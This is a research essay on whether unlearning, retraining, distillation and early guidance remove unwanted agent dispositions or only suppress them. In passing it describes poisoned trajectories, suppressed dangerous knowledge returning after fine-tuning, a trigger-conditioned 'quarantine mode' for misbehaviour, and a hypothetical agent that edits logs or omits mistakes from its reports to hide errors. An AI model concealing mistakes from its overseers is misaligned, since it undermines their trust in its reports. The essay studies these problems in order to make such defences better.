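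A further experiment avoids part of this problem. Gong and colleagues distorted the actions in a small share of the recordings, which cut the hopper's average return by 37%. After the agents unlearned the distorted recordings, their return recovered to the level of agents trained on clean data. This is better evidence that unlearning can undo a harmful influence on behaviour, at least when somebody knows which recordings caused it. Unlearning would therefore suit the case of the hectic home, but not a habit that the robot picked up from thousands of unlabelled recordings.

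### Forgetting a sequence of actions

Language-model agents can also learn unwanted behaviour from successful examples. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, imagine a poisoned recording in which an agent puts an alarm clock on a desk, as asked, but also runs a microwave on the way. Because the clock ends up on the desk, the agent earns the full reward. Running a microwave is sometimes right, so Shi and Wang try to make the agent forget the whole sequence rather than the single action.

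Their method builds on GRPO, in which an agent attempts a task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. They add the forbidden sequence to the group as if the agent had just produced it, and give it a lower reward than the worst real attempt. The training signal for the forbidden sequence is then

$$\max\left(\frac{r_f - \mu}{\sigma},\; -\lambda\right),$$

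where $r_f$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the real attempts only. If four real attempts each earn 10 and the forbidden one gets 9.9, the real attempts receive a signal of 0 and, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the forbidden one receives −0.1. Including the forbidden sequence in the average would have given +0.5 to each real attempt, although none was better than the others, and −2 to the forbidden one.

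Shi and Wang measured forgetting in two ways. Exact match is how often the agent repeats the forbidden sequence action for action. For similarity, another language model judges how alike the two strategies are, considering the places visited and the order of the main steps. The results before and after unlearning were:

| Tasks | Exact match | Similarity | Success on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
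| Household, cleaning an object | 33.9% → 1.4% | 83.0% → 60.5% | 91.5% → 88.4% |
| Household, random mixture | 19.0% → 6.7% | 75.4% → 70.4% | 82.0% → 87.0% |
| Online shopping | 19.4% → 3.9% | 86.5% → 79.5% | 68.1% → 76.2% |

The agents nearly stopped repeating the sequences and remained good at the tasks. Older unlearning methods often achieved only one of these. On the cleaning tasks, one older method cut exact matches to 0.2% and similarity to 13%, but the agent then succeeded less than 1% of the time.

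However, exact match is easy to lower. Ordinary GRPO on *other* tasks, with no forgetting signal, reduced it from 33.9% to 23.4% on the cleaning tasks, while similarity stayed at 83.0%. In one of Shi and Wang's examples, the original agent went to a dresser, took an alarm clock, carried it to the desk and put it down. After unlearning, the agent did the same things but looked in an empty drawer first, so its actions no longer counted as a match.

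The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Some similarity is unavoidable, because any agent that cleans an apple and puts it away has to find the apple and wash it. A score of 60.5% might mean that much of the old strategy remains, or that the task can be done in only a few ways. A comparison with agents that had never learned the forbidden sequence would help distinguish these explanations. Shi and Wang leave for future work the question of whether further training would bring the sequences back.

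### The tendency behind the sequence

Suppose the household robot has five ways of hurrying past the vases and takes each 18% of the time. It takes the careful route in the remaining 10% of cases. If training eliminates one hurried path and leaves the odds among the other routes unchanged, the robot still hurries in

$$\frac{4 \times 18}{4 \times 18 + 10} \approx 88\%$$

of cases, down from 90%. A test that looks only for the missing path would give the treatment a perfect score.

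The same problem arises when an agent uses an action as a means to something else. An agent that edits a log to hide its mistakes may, after enough penalties for editing logs, leave the mistakes out of its reports instead. It may therefore edit logs less often while its tendency to conceal stays the same or even grows stronger. Shi and Wang's experiments can't show whether such a motive would survive their method, because their forbidden sequences for the cleaning tasks were mostly successful solutions (595 of 650), and nothing suggests that the agents had an unwanted motive for choosing them.

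### Keep the experience, replace the policy

The methods above try to remove a disposition from a trained network. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead discard the network and keep the data it collected. They studied the bias created by the novelty bonus that many agents receive for exploring. In theory, the bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, leaving a policy that pursues only the task. In the two tasks where they tracked the bonus, it never fell to zero, and in one it increased.

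In their method, one policy explores and trains on the task reward plus an exploration bonus. A new policy then trains on all the explorer's recordings and any earlier ones, using pessimistic offline learning and the task reward alone. They demonstrate this in a small maze where the original recordings show a long route over a wall, but a shorter route runs under it. With a large bonus, the explorer found both sides of the wall but then kept exploring instead of going to the goal. The new policy learned the shorter route from the explorer's recordings, even though none of them showed the best path from start to finish.

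Across six tasks with a robotic hand or in a simulated kitchen, the method raised the average score from 66.7 to 84.3 with one learning algorithm and from 65.6 to 75.0 with another. The comparison agents had no novelty bonus, so some of the gain may come from better exploration. Two running tasks allow a more direct comparison with the explorer itself, which succeeded 27.5% of the time, while the new policy succeeded 73% of the time, although it also trained more often on the rare successes.

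A new network might learn better than an old one, as happens when periodic resets restore plasticity. To check this, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained another new policy on the same records but left the bonus in. It did much worse, so a fresh start wasn't enough without removing the bonus. Pessimism mattered too. In two tasks, a standard algorithm without it learned nothing useful from the same records because its value estimates exploded.

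Training a new policy on the explorer's recordings is a promising way to remove a tendency that comes from the training signal, because the new policy inherits neither the bonus nor the weights that the bonus shaped. But biases in the recordings remain. Pessimism counts against a long route that the explorer rarely or never took, and recordings that stop at every fall may produce an apparent survival instinct. And if the task reward doesn't account for vases, this procedure won't make the robot careful around them.

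### Suppressed or gone?

Researchers have studied the difference between removal and suppression most closely in language models, mainly for knowledge and skills. The usual unlearning methods tend to suppress these rather than remove them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers models seemed to have forgotten came back when their internal activations were shifted, without retraining, and that the effect carried over between languages. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text can also restore forgotten content, and that text with a similar sentence structure worked better than text on the same topic.

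Imperfect unlearning methods might explain this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when unlearning looks perfect from a model's outputs. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable.

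When both models were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. Its outputs had matched those of a model that had never learned Korean, but its weights still made Korean easy to recover. The same happened with models that were supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The researchers also trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce the oracle's outputs, a procedure called distillation. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Distillation helped with ordinary unlearning methods as well. When Lee and colleagues suppressed a skill in a model and then distilled that model into a new network, the new network was much slower to relearn the skill, in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never trained on it. The new network starts from random weights, so it can learn only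 from the old model's outputs, which no longer show the suppressed skill.

Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one instead:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ is random noise. The damaged network then learns to reproduce the outputs of the suppressed one. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what is hidden in the weights but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. On a 2-billion-parameter model with knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons, it made relearning slower but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Lee and colleagues think this cost arose because they could afford only a brief repair.

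Nobody has shown that distillation removes dispositions in the same way. It plausibly could, because a new network has no pretrained tendency to revert to. But distillation passes on whatever the old model still does. If the suppressed robot is careful in most of the rooms used for distillation but hurries slightly more than it should in a few, the new robot will learn to do that too. Its behaviour in other rooms depends on how it generalises, which needs a separate test.

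### A test for the robot

A fair test needs three robots. The first learns from recordings that include the hectic home and is then treated by unlearning, retraining or distillation. The second has the same pretraining but is only briefly fine-tuned to take the long route in a few rooms, which probably suppresses the habit of hurrying rather than removing it. For the third, the researchers replace the recordings from the hectic home with an equal number from a calm one, so it never acquires the habit. All three should be able to walk either route on request, and before the test they should hurry equally rarely in the familiar rooms.

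The researchers would first put the robots in new rooms with glasses or laptops instead of vases, where the robots could avoid breaking these objects by slowing down or moving them aside. If the treated robot hurried more than the one from the calm home, the tendency to hurry would have survived the treatment, even if the treated robot behaved well in familiar rooms.

If there were no difference, the researchers would try to teach all three robots to hurry, using the same recordings of people hurrying in a single room. Recordings are better than a reward for speed because, if the robots learned by trial and error, a tiny difference in how often they tried the short route could be mistaken for a memory of earlier training. Harmless training on other tasks would also be worth including, but, as with Tice and colleagues' language models, it wouldn't show how the robots respond to training in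 the opposite direction.

Let $T$ be the number of recordings a robot needs before it hurries half the time in rooms that the recordings don't show. The treatment's score is

$$\frac{T_{\text{treated}} - T_{\text{suppressed}}}{T_{\text{never}} - T_{\text{suppressed}}}.$$

Lee and colleagues use a score of the same form, based on performance after relearning. If the briefly fine-tuned robot needs 20 recordings, the robot from the calm home needs 200 and the treated robot needs 155, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 would mean that the treatment had only suppressed the habit, while a score near 1 across several runs would be good evidence of removal. A score well above 1 would suggest that the treatment had added something new, such as an inability to learn the short route. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' agents became worse in the forgotten environment than agents that had never been there.

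## Does it help to guide behaviour during pretraining?

Designers could try to influence what a robot practises from the start, instead of relying on unlearning, retraining or distillation after it has acquired a habit. Skill discovery is an obvious place to do this, because its usual objective doesn't rule out skills that nobody wants. Language model developers can do something similar in midtraining by adding documents about how an AI system should behave.

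Such guidance clearly changes what comes out of pretraining. There is much less evidence that it works better early than late.

### Learning from comparisons

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* builds on LSD, the skill-discovery method that rewards distance. From time to time during practice, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns to score each step so that the totals for the two stretches, $R_1$ and $R_2$, predict these choices:

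$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If one stretch scores 2 more than the other, the network predicts that the person will prefer it 88% of the time. The robot then practises with the reward

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{human}} + r_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Suppose a step that breaks a vase earns the household robot 1.0 for diversity and a harmless step earns 0.8. If the learned score is −1 for breakage and 0 otherwise, the harmless step earns more in total only when $\alpha$ is above 0.2. With $\alpha$ at −0.2, the breaking step would earn 1.2, so the robot would be rewarded for going against the same preferences. The researchers found that a negative $\alpha$ produces skills contrary to what people want, and they warn against using one.

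In the simplest test, an agent moved around a circular room with four hazardous areas. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. The guided skills mostly avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well. A second program learned to reach random goals by choosing among the finished skills, without any information about hazards. It reached 98.5% of the goals with the guided skills, at an average hazard cost of 6.7, and 99.5% with LSD's skills, at an average hazard cost of 12.0. SMERL, a method that satisfies the preferences first and adds variety afterwards, had a lower hazard cost of 3.9 but reached only 69% of the goals.

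A formula supplied nearly all the "human" preferences. In the circular room, it rewarded distance from the start and long steps, and deducted a point for being in a hazard. For the one test with real people, the researchers themselves compared 1,400 pairs of paths, which took an hour. A model trained on their answers then replaced them during practice, and the results were similar to the formula's. So the method tolerates some noise in human answers, but these judges knew the task well and agreed on what they wanted.

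The agent in the circular room also sensed only its own coordinates, so it could learn to avoid four places but could not recognise a hazard if somebody moved it. By the definition used here, avoiding those places is a habit tied to one setting.

### Videos, descriptions and a few labels

Three other methods multiply the diversity reward by a measure of how desirable the behaviour is, instead of adding a separate score:

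$$r = w \cdot (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z.$$

These methods differ in where $w$ comes from. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on four videos of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour, and used its estimated probability that a step is desirable as $w$. Without guidance, a simulated four-legged robot mainly learned to roll. With it, the robot ran upright in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. A version that encouraged desirable behaviour without penalising undesirable behaviour failed to capture what the good videos showed. But for these running tasks, the good videos came from agents that had already trained on the true task reward for more than two million steps, so an agent had to learn the task before the guidance was available.

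*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the videos with written descriptions. Its method, FoG, uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to compare the current image with two descriptions. The weight is 1 if the image is closer to "stands normally" and usually 0 if it is closer to "flips over". A simulated cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes without guidance and rarely with it. Descriptions can also specify things that are hard to put into a formula. Ten people compared videos of a humanoid trained to look "twisted" with videos of an unguided one, and they picked the guided one as more twisted 90% of the time.

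In Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, the guidance is about 40 labels, each marking a stretch of 20 steps as bad, neutral or good. Like METRA, the method learns a map in which states a few steps apart lie close together. It then finds the distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the current state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples:

$$w = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}.$$

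At distances of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weight is 0.46, so a step near a bad example earns less than half the usual reward. Luan and colleagues scored each set of skills by subtracting the number of unsafe squares visited from the number of safe ones. When an ant-like robot was supposed to stay in the northern part of the plane, the score was −1,426 without guidance and 1,333 with it. A hand-written, error-free weight gave 1,381. In another task, people provided the labels in five runs, and the average score was 361, compared with 362 for simulated labels.

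These results don't establish which method is best, because Luan and colleagues compared their method with a version of the video method that had no expert videos, and Yang and colleagues changed what the video method's agent could see.

Multiplying by the weight worked better than adding it in both experiments that compared the two. Adding it instead cut COLLIE's score in a landscape with four holes from 1,149 to 354. One likely reason is that a positive bonus rewards a robot for standing still in an approved spot, while a multiplier rewards only movement. Adding probably worked in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* because its preference formula also favoured movement.

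Multiplying also has a weakness, because a weight of zero gives a bad step no reward but doesn't penalise it. Normally a robot can't gain reward by walking in circles, since each step back cancels the reward from a step forward. If steps back past the vases count for nothing, a robot in a closed house could in principle gain reward on every lap by walking forward through the hall and returning past the vases.

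### Guiding language models with documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more compassionate. They wrote roughly 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider, and never told the model to care about it. Another copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then went through ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals. A second language model graded their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare:

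| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage had disappeared by the last row. The advantage may also have had little to do with format, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on 0.19 million. Both copies were already assistants before this training, so the comparison provides little evidence about early guidance.

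But the documents may still have had an effect, since the last row shows only that they no longer worked better than the questions and answers. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the animal documents with documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people, whom those documents never mentioned, and this difference remained after instruction training. A tendency that spreads from animals to people looks more like a value than avoiding four places in a room does. The evidence is thin, since the test of compassion for people had 15 questions and measured what the model wrote rather than what it did.

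O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, aimed instead to limit the damage if a model is later trained on harmful examples. They invented a word for a quarantine mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In these documents, AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode for research purposes and behave well everywhere else. After ordinary training on 200,000 conversations, they trained the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

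Without that prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents about the mode. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the examples still carried over. For instance, if the dangerous advice was in German, the model tended to answer in German afterwards.

The effect of the midtraining had therefore lasted through the 200,000 conversations and changed what the model learned from the harmful examples. But the model also gave risky advice without the invented word. Telling it in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. Using more documents didn't reliably help. A model trained on 1.8 billion tokens of them did worse than one trained on 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that,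 with enough examples, a model learns the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it. The same method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

### Is early guidance better than late guidance?

The strongest argument for guiding a robot early is that late guidance can't repair a robot that broke during practice. This holds even if no disposition learned in pretraining lasts. However, *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* and COLLIE both begin with little or no guidance, and people can only label falls that have already happened. On a real robot, these methods would reduce accidents but not prevent the first ones.

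A second argument is that guided skills are a better starting point for later tasks. Luan and colleagues tested their ant's skills on a task that rewarded movement and penalised unsafe areas. The table gives the average score of randomly chosen skills and the score of the best one:

| Safe area | Average, unguided | Average, guided | Best, unguided | Best, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | −1,897 | 1,054 | 1,249 | 1,460 |
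| Everywhere except four holes | 224 | 651 | 1,193 | 1,252 |
| Inside a circle | −1,149 | −913 | 265 | 674 |

In the first task, guidance during pretraining greatly improved the average skill. But trying out the unguided skills and keeping the best one, which is itself a form of late guidance, recovered most of the benefit in the first two tasks. In the circle task, early guidance still had a clear advantage, perhaps because few unguided skills stay in such a small area.

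COLLIE also provides a small test of timing within pretraining. Luan and colleagues either applied the guidance at full strength from the start or phased it in over the first fifth of training:

| Task | Full guidance from the start | Phased in |
|---|---|---|
| North only | 1,121 | 1,333 |
| Everywhere except four holes | 992 | 1,149 |
| Inside a circle | 320 | 362 |

The slower start did better on average in every task, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Early guidance also relied on fewer labels and a less developed map, so it was probably less accurate.

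In language models, a method applied late in training, called inoculation prompting, did surprisingly well. Developers prompt the model to give harmful advice while training it on harmful examples, then remove the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that this reduced risky advice more than their midtraining did and worked about equally well on broader tests, without needing any midtraining documents. Results were closer when they used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice. In that setting, the best midtraining mixture gave more consistent results across runs than prompting, but prompting did better when the training also rewarded following instructions.

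None of these projects tests whether the same guidance has a longer-lasting effect when given early or late, with equal data and computation. For the household robot, such a test could give two robots the same 40 labels and the same number of practice steps, with one using the labels in the first half of practice and the other in the second. Both would then train on a task that slightly rewards walking past the vases before entering a new house. The nearest result for language models is from Lu and colleagues' control experiment on training order, in which safety text protected refusals only when it came last.

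### What guidance can cost

The clearest drawback of guidance is a narrower range of skills. In the landscape with four holes, the unguided ant scored slightly higher than the guided one (1,179 against 1,149), although a larger share of the squares it visited were unsafe. Luan and colleagues' averages imply that it visited roughly 1,780 safe squares and 600 unsafe ones, while the guided ant visited about 1,280 and 130. With guidance, the ant visited nearly four-fifths fewer unsafe squares but also over a quarter fewer safe ones. Some of the squares it missed lie just behind the holes, because a skill that heads north takes the ant around a hole and then straight on north.

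Very strict guidance can stop exploration almost entirely. When Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged robot no reward for steps that ended in a flip, it flipped less than 20% of the time but hardly left its starting point. When they let it keep a tenth of the reward for such steps, it stopped flipping and travelled much further. Combining two instructions was harder still. A cheetah meant to avoid both flipping and one side of its track learned only to avoid flipping.

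An adjustable $\alpha$ is a partial answer. In one version of *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, the robot practises with five values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its user chooses a value afterwards. At 0 the skills resemble LSD's, and higher values give safer but less varied skills. Intermediate values that the robot never practised with also worked, but values outside the range didn't. Because the user can turn the guidance off, pretraining leaves them to choose whether the robot avoids the hazards.

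That control changes only how strongly the preferences count. If the person who compared the robot's movements cared about vases but not about waking the baby, no value of $\alpha$ will make the robot quiet. A household with different preferences would have to provide its own comparisons. COLLIE makes this easier because it needs only about 40 labels. With 10 labels, though, its average score in the north-only task fell from 1,333 to 801 and varied widely between runs.

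Guidance can also pass on mistakes. When Yang and colleagues trained the video classifier on images with a coloured floor, it learned to use the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture. It then classified flips it hadn't seen before as acceptable, and the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this shortcut and used plain floors in their videos of running and flipping. In FoG, deliberately reversing some of the scores increased flipping but hardly affected how far the cheetah travelled, so the problem would not have shown up in a measure of variety alone.

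The documents about animals raise a similar concern. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced higher compassion scores (46.7%) than those written by two other models (37.3% and 38.4%). They suggest that Gemini's documents may be higher quality. But the same Gemini model graded the answers, so it may also have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. They haven't yet compared its grades with human experts' grades.

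Some of these mistakes are easier to correct later than others. If a robot has learned to avoid a harmless room but can still enter it, a reward for going there may be enough. If guidance kept every skill out of that room, the robot will have to practise again, because choosing among the finished skills won't help, as in the house with the slipping wheels. So designers who are unsure of their preferences have a reason to keep some reward for behaviour they disapprove of, at least in simulation, where a fall does no damage.
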